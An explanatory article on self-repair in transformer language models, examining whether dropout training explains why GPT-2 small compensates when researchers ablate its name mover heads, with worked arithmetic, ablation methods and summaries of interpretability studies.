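# Dropout and co-adaptation as an explanation of self-repair in language models

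## What self-repair is and how it is measured

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained language model to lose less performance than expected when a researcher disables one of its parts. Parts that run later change their output, which offsets some of the loss. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) shows this on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Three small units help produce the right name, but disabling all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because other units that normally contribute little take over.

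Self-repair complicates interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its answers, often by disabling parts and observing what goes wrong. A part that matters can look dispensable if other parts compensate for its loss. It is also unclear why self-repair happens. One proposed explanation is dropout, a training technique that switches off random pieces of a network while it learns. Evaluating that explanation requires an exact measure of self-repair, and the measure depends on how these models are built.

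### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates, at each position, how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at each position becomes a running sum of the original vector and the layers' outputs so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

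Two kinds of component write to it: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the sentence about Mary and John, for example, a head can copy the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end, where the model needs it. MLP layers process each position separately, and each layer consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes GPT-2 small as having twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

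After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so studies of self-repair usually subtract the average logit from each token's logit and use only the difference.

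The additive design has a convenient consequence. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the outputs of the individual parts at the final position, counting the initial token vector as one of them. The final residual stream r is their sum:

r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

If one also treats the rescaling factor of the final normalisation as a fixed number, the logit of any particular token splits up in the same way:

logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + constant

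The vector w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", and w·C₁ measures how far the output of part 1 points in that direction. Calculating the same product for each part of the model shows how much that part has added to the score.

### Three ways to remove a part

Reading off a part's contribution shows what it writes into the output, but not what would happen without it. To find that out, researchers use ablation. They run the trained model, replace the part's output with something else, and see what changes. They have to substitute something because a later layer always receives some vector, and there is no vector that means "nothing here".

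Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, which zeroing the head also removes. They found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the part's average output over a set of reference texts. If a head always outputs a name, the average still shows that a name is present but not which one. Resample ablation substitutes the output that the same part produced on a different, unrelated text. The part really does produce this value, though it carries the wrong information. A single draw can be unrepresentative, so researchers average the results over many draws.

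Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation can hurt a model. It deletes information that the model needed, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false information, so that they treat the text as a different text or receive a combination of signals that never came up in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement for each part of GPT-2 small that least harmed performance on the task of supplying the right name. For the median part, this replacement did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. This suggests that most of the damage measured by the usual methods comes from the values they insert rather than from the loss of the part.

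Comparing figures across studies therefore requires care, because the main studies used different ablation methods. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, resampled from other prompts in the same collection of factual statements. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resampled from the general text that models train on.

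### Direct effect and total effect

We can measure how much a head matters for a token in two ways. The direct effect is what the head adds to the token's logit through the residual stream alone, with every later part held at its output from the undisturbed run. It is the head's term w·C in the sum above. The total effect is the change in the logit when we ablate the head and let all later parts respond to the altered residual stream. McGrath and colleagues take both terms from causal inference, where the total effect of a cause includes its direct effect on an outcome and any effect it has through intermediaries.

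McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers of the model they studied, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested, because later parts of the model compensated for some of the loss. They had expected at least as much damage, since ablating a head removes its own contribution to the logit and may also disrupt later parts that use its output. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and a later MLP layer adds another 0.2 in response to the head's output, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.7 without this compensation.

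### The formula

Rushing and Nanda turned that difference into a measure for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

The logit here is that of the correct next token. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on that logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which does almost nothing for this token, so the head's direct effect drops from 0.5 to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the rest of the model did not respond, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the lost 0.5 that later computation restored.

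Other outcomes for the same head show how to read the scale.

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later parts do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | The loss passes through to the output in full |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | More than complete repair |

A value of zero can mean either that nothing changed downstream or that gains in one place cancelled losses in another. Rushing and Nanda call negative values "downstream breakage" and do not count them as self-repair. The naive expectation predicts this breakage. On individual tokens, the value can even exceed the head's own direct effect, which means that the correct token scores higher with the head removed.

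For heads that push the correct token's logit down, a negative result from the formula indicates repair. If a head has a direct effect of −0.5, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the rest of the model has moved it 0.3 back towards its original value, and the formula gives −0.3.

### What the number leaves open

The formula measures an outcome, and several quite different processes can produce the same value. For example, a later head may contribute more after an earlier one is removed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect when they saw it between whole attention layers.

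Repair can also come from a part that contributes *less*. Some parts counteract what an earlier part wrote, which researchers call erasure. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early part adds x to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Ablating the early part also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3x while the direct effect falls by x, so the formula gives self-repair of 0.7x, although no part has taken over the early part's role. Similar opposition is common in runs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, which they tentatively attribute to the dropout blocks in the architecture.

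The final normalisation also affects measured self-repair. The direct effect is calculated with the normalisation's scaling factor held fixed, but removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. This raises the correct token's logit if it was already high, and the formula counts the rise as self-repair even when no head or neuron has changed its output.

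In the most recent account, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further and deny that the model reacts to a loss in any special way. They asked four models whether simple statements were true or false and located one or two neurons in each that carried somewhat more than half of the verdict. They turned that signal down in steps, through neutral to its opposite, rather than deleting it, and measured what later units contributed at each step. If a unit were a backup that switches on when something fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Within the range of naturally occurring values, 68 of the 81 later units they tested instead responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposing direction. They interpret these units as counterweights that were already coupled to the main neurons before ablation released them.

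The evidence for this is good but narrow. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, with units chosen because their weights point toward words for truth and falsehood. In a smaller test on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the pattern. If the account holds more widely, an explanation based on training would need to show why training leaves parts of a model opposing each other, rather than why it produces a separate emergency response.

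### Why it is puzzling, and where dropout comes in

When a language model is in use, all its components, including its attention heads, are present for every token, so the ability to work without one has no evident purpose. McGrath and colleagues remark that this ability looks like a waste of parameters. It isn't obvious why training a model to predict text well should favour one that can also do so with components missing.

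Self-repair may be a by-product that serves no purpose. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves by design, but grew more doubtful when they found that part of the effect came from normalisation. Ablation puts a model into internal states that perhaps no text would produce, and its behaviour in those states need not serve any purpose.

Self-repair may result from training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. A network trained this way may learn to work with some activations missing, and so also work when a component is ablated after training. McGrath and colleagues credit the idea to Wang and colleagues, who had found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

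The claim that dropout explains self-repair can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence. If it means that dropout is necessary for self-repair, a single model that repairs itself after training without any dropout refutes it. If it means that dropout is sufficient, the way to test it is to look for models that were trained with dropout and show no self-repair. If it means only that dropout increases self-repair, testing it requires comparing models that differ only in their dropout. The third claim can be true even if the first two are false, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer even though some nonsmokers get it and some smokers don't.

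## How dropout could produce self-repair

A network trained with dropout could tolerate missing parts in two ways. In load sharing, several parts always do a share of the same job, so losing one removes only its share. In conditional compensation, a later part contributes more because an earlier part's output is missing. Only conditional compensation counts as self-repair in the formula, and working out when dropout would favour it requires some arithmetic.

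### Dropout step by step

Training runs an example through the network, measures the error and shifts every weight (the strength of a connection between two units) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) changes this procedure by multiplying a layer's outputs by a random mask before the layer passes them on. The mask is redrawn for each example, and its entry for each unit is 0 with probability p, the drop rate, and 1 otherwise. Units with an entry of 0 output nothing for that example, and the correction that follows doesn't change their weights.

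Masking also weakens the signal. At a drop rate p of 0.5, the next layer receives on average half of what the full layer would send. To make up for this, the procedure divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p. If four units output 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the mask keeps the 3 and the 4, the next layer receives 6, 0, 8 and 0. Averaged over many masks, each unit still delivers its original value. One can also leave the outputs unscaled during training and shrink the weights afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights.

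The trained model runs without a dropout mask, so every unit contributes to every answer. Any tolerance the model has for missing parts must therefore be in its weights.

### Co-adaptation

In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. They blamed much of this on co-adaptation, in which a feature detector (a unit that responds to some pattern in the input) is "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors".

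Suppose the correct output is 1, and one unit contributes 3 while another contributes −2. Their sum is correct, but the −2 is useful only as a correction to the 3. Ordinary training does not penalize this arrangement. Dropout sometimes removes one of the two units, which makes the output badly wrong, so training updates push each unit towards a value that helps whether or not the other is present.

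Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to produce a success than one plot that needs all fifty people to play their parts. If each conspirator independently turns up with probability 0.9, all fifty turn up about 0.5% of the time, while all the members of a given group of five turn up 59% of the time.

Both papers offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that dropout lowers error on new examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, Hinton and colleagues cite 160 errors as the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks. Dropping half of the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights cut this to about 130 errors, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110. On ImageNet, a much harder task with photographs of 1,000 kinds of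 object, dropout in one layer reduced their network's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

The other evidence is a set of pictures showing what the units respond to. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce MNIST digits, one with dropout and one without. The two did about equally well on new digits. With dropout, many units responded to recognisable strokes, edges and spots, whereas without it individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. The researchers conclude that dropout breaks up co-adaptations and that this is probably the main reason it helps.

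The benchmark results are strong evidence that dropout reduces overfitting, but little evidence of why. Hinton and colleagues themselves give a second explanation, that dropout approximates averaging the predictions of a huge number of different networks. The pictures are more direct evidence about co-adaptation, but judging by eye that a unit looks meaningful doesn't measure how much it depends on its neighbours. The pictures also don't show what the remaining units would do if someone removed one from the trained network.

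In a later theoretical paper, *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), Helmbold and Long found that dropout can lead to negative weights even when the correct output is simply the sum of the inputs. Some units then subtract from what others add, which Helmbold and Long regard as arguably a form of co-adaptation. So it seems that dropout tends to prevent co-adaptation but doesn't always do so.

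Self-repair poses a further difficulty because a backup head's usefulness depends on a few other specific heads. It contributes mainly when they fail, and dropout was supposed to discourage this kind of dependence on particular partners. Under the original argument, dropout should produce units that are useful on their own in many contexts, which sounds more like load sharing than a system of backups.

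### Load sharing

The simplest case has two units in the same layer. The network should produce a quantity u, which varies across examples with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit writes w₁u and the other writes w₂u, where w₁ and w₂ are trainable weights. Dropout multiplies each contribution by its own random factor, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p).

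The expected squared error then has two parts. One comes from the average output missing the target, and the other from the random variation around that average:

expected error = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (p/(1 − p)) × (w₁² + w₂²)

Without dropout, p is zero, so the second part is zero too. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then gives an error of zero, so minimizing the error does not favor having one unit write all of u over having each write half, or having one write 3u and the other −2u.

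With dropout, the sum of the squared weights matters. Among pairs of weights that total 1, this sum is 1 for 1 and 0, 0.68 for 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 13 for 3 and −2. An even split gives the smallest sum of squares for a given total. At p = 0.1, the lowest expected error with a single unit is 0.10, at a weight of 0.9. With two equal units, it falls to about 0.053, at weights of about 0.47 each. More units lower it further, to λ/(n + λ) for n equal units, where λ is p/(1 − p).

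Now ablate one of the two units in the finished network. Its direct effect disappears, a loss of 0.47u. The other unit goes on writing 0.47u as before, because nothing in its computation depends on its neighbour. The output falls by 0.47u, exactly as much as the direct effect, so the measured self-repair is zero. The network has become more robust, since losing a unit now costs half of the output instead of nearly all of it, but it hasn't repaired anything. (In a real language model the final normalisation could still restore a little of the loss.)

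Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a general version of this result. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whose units simply add up weighted inputs. For each hidden unit i, call its incoming weights vᵢ and its outgoing weights uᵢ. Training with dropout then amounts to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty:

λ × (‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + ‖u₂‖²‖v₂‖² + …)

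The bars denote the length of a vector, so each term measures the squared strength of one unit. For a given total strength, this sum is smallest when all the units are equally strong. Mianjy and colleagues also showed that one can always rearrange such a network to make its units equally strong without changing what it computes. This rearrangement lowers the penalty of any network with unequal units, so the best solutions under dropout have equally strong units. They write that dropout favours hidden nodes "with limited overall influence rather than a few important ones".

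Networks with nonlinear units are harder to analyse, but they show some of the same tendency. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, worked out how training proceeds in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network and see a new example at every step. Without dropout, the hidden units picked up similar random errors because they all trained on the same examples. Dropout made these errors less alike, so they partly cancelled when the network summed its units. But when the probability of keeping a unit was below a critical value, every unit remained a blend of everything the teacher did instead of taking on a distinct job. Self-repair studies usually start by finding a head with a distinct job, so heavy dropout might leave fewer such heads to find.

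A network can share load without filling up with duplicate units. Srivastava and colleagues argue that copying each unit is a poor defence against dropout, just as repeating a message is a poor way to use a noisy telephone line. The two-unit example has only one quantity to produce, so copies are the only option. A real layer has to produce many quantities with a limited number of units, and it can spread each one over overlapping groups of units. The evidence is mixed, however. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that under dropout the incoming weights of hidden units tend to gather along a few separate directions, so many units respond to nearly the same thing.

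### Conditional compensation

Suppose instead that the two units are in different layers, so the later one can read the earlier one's output. The earlier unit writes u in full, and training drops it with probability p. This calculation leaves out the rescaling, which only multiplies the output by a constant that the weights can absorb.

If nothing else supplies u, the error is u² whenever the earlier unit is missing, and the expected error is p. Suppose instead that the later unit writes u only when the earlier output is missing. If training can drop the later unit too, an error remains only when both are missing, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.1, the expected error falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Equal load sharing would need eleven units to reach the same error.

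Without dropout, the earlier unit is always present, so the error is zero with or without a backup. Because a backup would never reduce the error during training, no correction pushes the later unit towards becoming one.

Ablating the earlier unit in the trained network removes its direct effect of u, but the later unit then writes u instead, so the output stays the same and the measured self-repair is complete.

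| Arrangement | Expected error at p = 0.1 | Best error without dropout | Self-repair after ablating one active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit does the whole job | 0.10 | 0 | None |
| Two units share it equally | 0.053 | 0 | None |
| A later unit steps in when needed | 0.01 | 0 | Complete |

A backup requires more than a shared load does. The later unit must have its own access to u, which is easy in the sentence about Mary and John because the name is still in the text for a later head to copy. The later unit's output must also depend on whether the earlier unit has already written u. This rules out units in the same layer, which all receive the same input and don't receive one another's output. A later unit can meet this requirement without a special failure detector by writing u minus whatever the earlier unit wrote. Its response then grows in proportion to the loss, as it did in most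 of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested.

Earlier work on simpler models gives some reason to think that dropout leaves room for such occasional contributors. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied dropout on the inputs of models such as logistic regression, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability. They showed that dropout acts approximately like a penalty on large weights, but one that adapts to the data. For each example and each feature, the penalty is proportional to

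q(1 − q) × (feature value)² × (weight)²

where q is the probability that the model assigns. A feature costs nothing on examples where its value is zero. It also costs little where the model is confident, because q(1 − q) is small when q is close to 0 or 1. A feature that is usually absent but very informative when present can therefore keep a large weight.

Wager and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 useful features, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples with at least one useful feature active, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on weight size. A backup head resembles these rare useful features because it usually contributes little but occasionally matters a great deal. This is only an analogy, since the models in the experiment have no later layers that could respond to earlier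 ones. Wager and colleagues add that dropout favours rare features only if they work with others to produce confident predictions, which is another sign that dropout doesn't discourage every kind of cooperation.

These calculations include only one of two effects of dropout that Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated by experiment in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*. Dropout changes the expected error, which the calculations cover, but it also makes each correction to the weights noisier, which affects where training ends up. The calculations find the arrangement with the lowest expected error under dropout, but they don't show whether a network of realistic size will reach it, particularly when a half-built backup may bring little benefit.

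### Dropout should work against erasure

Erasure, where a later component partly cancels the output of an earlier one, also counts as self-repair, but the same kind of calculation suggests that dropout penalizes it.

Suppose an earlier unit writes x and a later unit subtracts 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. For this to equal the target u, x must be more than three times as large as u. Without dropout, the pair works as well as one unit that writes u directly. If training drops each unit with probability 0.1, the lowest expected error is about 0.44 for the pair and 0.10 for the single unit. The pair does worse because dropout sometimes removes the subtraction and leaves all of x.

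Unlike the backup in the previous example, the later unit here has no source of u of its own and can only subtract from what came before. Dropout should favour later parts that can supply the answer themselves and disfavour those that only subtract. If so, it would increase one source of self-repair and reduce another. Patrawala and colleagues found that GPT-2 lacks the opposition between neighbouring layers seen in most other model families, which is consistent with this, though GPT-2 differs from those families in many other ways.

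### Which kind of dropout could imitate the loss of a head

In a transformer, the units that training drops are usually not the ones that a researcher later ablates, although the discussion so far has treated them as the same. Hinton and colleagues dropped hidden units, while self-repair experiments remove attention heads or whole layers.

The code in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* makes it possible to see where the masks fall. Hugging Face is a company that distributes models and the software to run them, and this is its version of GPT-2. It has three kinds of dropout:

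- Embedding dropout applies to the vectors at the bottom of the model, before any head has run.
- Attention dropout applies inside each head, to the weights that determine how much the head reads from each earlier token.
- Residual dropout applies to the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer, just before it joins the residual stream.

The drop rate for each kind is 0.1 by default, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. These are the library's settings and may differ from those OpenAI used to train the model, so the claims about GPT-2 below are inferences from the code and its defaults.

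Embedding dropout damages the input to all heads alike, so it can't single out one head. Residual dropout can't either, because the code combines the outputs of a layer's twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers before applying the mask. Each zero in the mask therefore removes one coordinate for all twelve heads together. On average, the mask removes about 77 of the 768 coordinates and slightly enlarges the others. If a head's push towards "Mary" is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the mask typically changes that push by only about 1%. The change is larger if the push depends on a few coordinates, or if pushes in different coordinates largely cancel out. To remove the head's whole output, the mask would have to remove all 768 coordinates at once, which has a probability of 0.1 to the power of 768 and never happens in practice.

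GPT-2 small also doesn't apply dropout to individual neurons. Each MLP layer has 3,072 of them, but the code masks only the 768 numbers that the layer outputs. The classic argument that dropout stops hidden units from depending on one another therefore doesn't carry over directly to this model's neurons or heads.

Residual dropout is relevant to erasure because it adds noise to everything a layer writes. This noise affects two layers more when they write large opposing vectors than when they write small ones.

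Attention dropout comes closest to removing a head. At each position, a head assigns every token it can attend to a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and its output is the weighted sum of what it reads from those tokens. Dropout sets each weight to zero with probability 0.1, separately for each head and each position. If a head puts nearly all of its weight on "Mary" and dropout zeroes that weight, the head loses nearly all of its output at that position, and later layers receive almost what they would if the head had been removed there.

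Attention dropout stops a single head from reading the token it needs in one case out of ten. That is often enough for the model to learn from, since a later head that supplies the name would reduce the error. For two heads that both read "Mary", the probability of losing both is 0.01, and for three it is 0.001. Attention dropout would therefore have had the same effect as disabling all three name-supplying heads of GPT-2 small in only about one of every thousand relevant cases. A large training set contains many such cases, but because they are so rare, training only weakly favors preparing for them.

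Dropout also imitates ablation imperfectly in other ways. A head that divides its attention among ten tokens loses only a fraction of its output when one weight is dropped, so attention dropout trains the model to compensate for the loss of concentrated heads more than diffuse ones. It also removes a contribution, similar to zero ablation, and no kind of dropout in the code imitates resample ablation. A model may therefore have learned to compensate for a head whose output is missing but not for one that supplies the wrong name.

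Dropping whole heads or layers during training would remove most of these mismatches, but the GPT-2 code has no such step.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If dropout is *necessary* for self-repair, later parts of a model trained without it should not take over when an earlier part is removed. The two-unit example gives this some support, because a backup in that example has no benefit without dropout. But the example leaves out every other reason later parts might respond to earlier ones. Erasure, for instance, carries no penalty in the example when there is no dropout. Repair that comes only from the final normalisation would not refute the claim that dropout is necessary, since it requires no learned response.

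The claim that dropout is *sufficient* for self-repair looks doubtful even before any experiment. Load sharing also reduces the error under dropout but gives no self-repair, and some kinds of dropout barely resemble the loss of a head. It would count against sufficiency if a dropout-trained model lost little when a head was ablated, but lost exactly as much as the head's direct effect. An experiment that measures only how well performance holds up can't detect this, because load sharing and conditional compensation would both count as robustness.

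If dropout increases self-repair, otherwise identical models should show more of it at higher drop rates. In the two-unit example, adding a backup reduces the expected error by p − p², which is 0.09 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 0.16 at a rate of 0.2. Because of where the masks are applied, attention dropout should have a larger effect than residual dropout, and a model should compensate better for one missing head than for three. But dropout also encourages load sharing, which leaves less for a backup to do, and it discourages erasure. If these effects outweigh the benefit of backups, measured self-repair could fall as the drop rate rises, even in a model that dropout has made more robust.

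## GPT-2 small: the heads that take over when others are removed

The dropout hypothesis comes from a study of how GPT-2 small does one narrow task. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

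The model's score on a sentence was the logit of the right name (here "Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"), so it is positive when the model favors the right name. The score averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which were built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model rated the right name as more likely in 99.3% of the sentences.

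### The circuit

Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 attention heads, which they called a circuit. When they mean-ablated all the other heads, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

Early heads in the circuit detect that "John" has already occurred. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the end of the text, where it steers later heads away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

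Wang and colleagues checked that the name mover heads copy names in general by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names and lower those names' logits, which makes the right answer less likely on this task. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

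### The knockout

Several heads in the circuit seemed to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three they had already found, all at once, using averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then ablated the name movers and searched again for heads that act directly on the output. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. The team took the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name mover heads.

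The eight heads behave in different ways. In the intact model, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 prefers the first "John" and copies that. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". In their main text, Wang and colleagues describe it as copying that name, but in an appendix they describe it as writing against it.

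Gong and colleagues later measured how much each group contributes directly to the logit difference, before and after zero ablation of the name movers. They used 96 sentences from a single template, on which the logit difference is lower before ablation, at 2.57.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
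| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The formula for self-repair, applied to the logit difference, gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so the rest of the model restored about 89% of what the name movers had contributed. Only about half of the recovery came from the eight backup heads, and the rest came from other heads, including the negative heads.

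The order of the layers also limits which heads can respond to the removal of the name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and run before the third, so removing the name movers changes neither their input nor their output. Their measured effect can still rise, because later MLP layers and the final normalisation may treat the same output differently, but the two heads themselves are not compensating for the removal. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the removal of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the removal of all three.

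### The hypothesis

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that dropout during training caused the compensation, arguing in a single sentence that "the model was optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They did not test the hypothesis, and they called for more work on where the effect comes from and whether it occurs outside this one case. In an appendix, they added that the reason for the compensation and its mechanism were still unclear.

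Wang and colleagues hint at a rival explanation in a footnote to the same paper. They think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but they expect more redundancy on a narrow slice of the data. Two heads may do different jobs across all the text a model reads and still do the same thing in sentences about Mary and John. One could then take over from the other on this task without having been trained as a backup.

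### Heads that stop suppressing the name

Much of what is known about the mechanism comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which began with the negative head 10.7. On ordinary web text, they found that the head mainly does what they named copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

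The same process produces self-repair in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have much less of a prediction to suppress. To test this, McDougall and colleagues gave the negative heads the name movers' output from a sentence with unrelated names instead. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John". The gap in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, out of a total of 1 for each head.

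McDougall and colleagues also added up how much every later head's contribution changed when they ablated the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. This part of the repair is erasure, and nothing has taken over supplying the name.

### Heads that copy the name more strongly

McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover writes a name into the residual stream, it draws the attention of later negative heads towards that name in the text and turns the attention of later backup heads away from it. They calculated this effect for 141 names, using the weights through which each name mover influences the attention of each later head.

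In the intact model, then, the name movers inhibit the backup heads. Ablating the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly. The inhibition is built into the weights and present in every normal run, so the backup heads need no separate way to detect a failure.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they read the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". The name movers write along this direction, so if the backup heads read it, their output could depend on how much of the name was still missing. When the direction was removed from the signal that reaches the later heads, with the normalisation held fixed, most backup heads' contributions to the logit difference hardly changed.

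In another test, McDougall and colleagues added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the input that determines where a later head attends. The negative heads attended more and more to "Mary", even when the added signal contained only the "Mary" direction. That direction alone did not produce the expected decline in the backup heads' attention to the name. Some other part of the name movers' output must cause that decline, but they did not identify it.

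On the simplest account, a backup unit supplies whatever part of the answer earlier units have not already written. That is at best an approximation here. The backup heads depend on the name movers, but apparently not through how strongly GPT-2 small already predicts "Mary".

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by looking for changes along a known direction, from "John" to "Mary". Gong and colleagues developed a more general method, conditional co-ablation, which doesn't need to know the right answer. The researcher chooses a set of heads to remove, here the three name movers, and then tests every other head in two conditions:

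1. With the name movers in place, ablate the head and record how the logits change.
2. With the name movers already ablated, ablate the head as well and record how much further the logits change.

The score is the difference in size between the two effects:

score = size of the effect without the name movers − size of the effect with them

The method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by the probability that the intact model gives it, and averages this over the test sentences. Changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens therefore have little influence, and shifting all logits by the same amount has no influence. A head scores zero if removing it has an equally large effect with and without the name movers, or no effect in either case. A backup head scores high because removing it does more damage once the name movers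 are gone.

A randomly chosen backup head from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard method that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact model reached 67%, where chance is 50%. But only four of the eight backup heads ranked in the top eight.

The result was specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed these matched sets instead, the listed backup heads outranked other heads only about 40% of the time.

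High agreement with the list is partly expected, because Wang and colleagues also chose their backup heads as those whose contribution grew after the knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without ablating the name movers, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original one. The other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new, so the original eight are probably not the only heads that compensate. Conditional co-ablation ranked the five even more accurately, at 98%.

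The individual changes are modest. In the intact model, head 10.6 already attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are ablated, it adds 0.21, which is still small next to the 2.52 that the name movers supplied. The recovery is the sum of many such changes, and no single head replaces the name movers.

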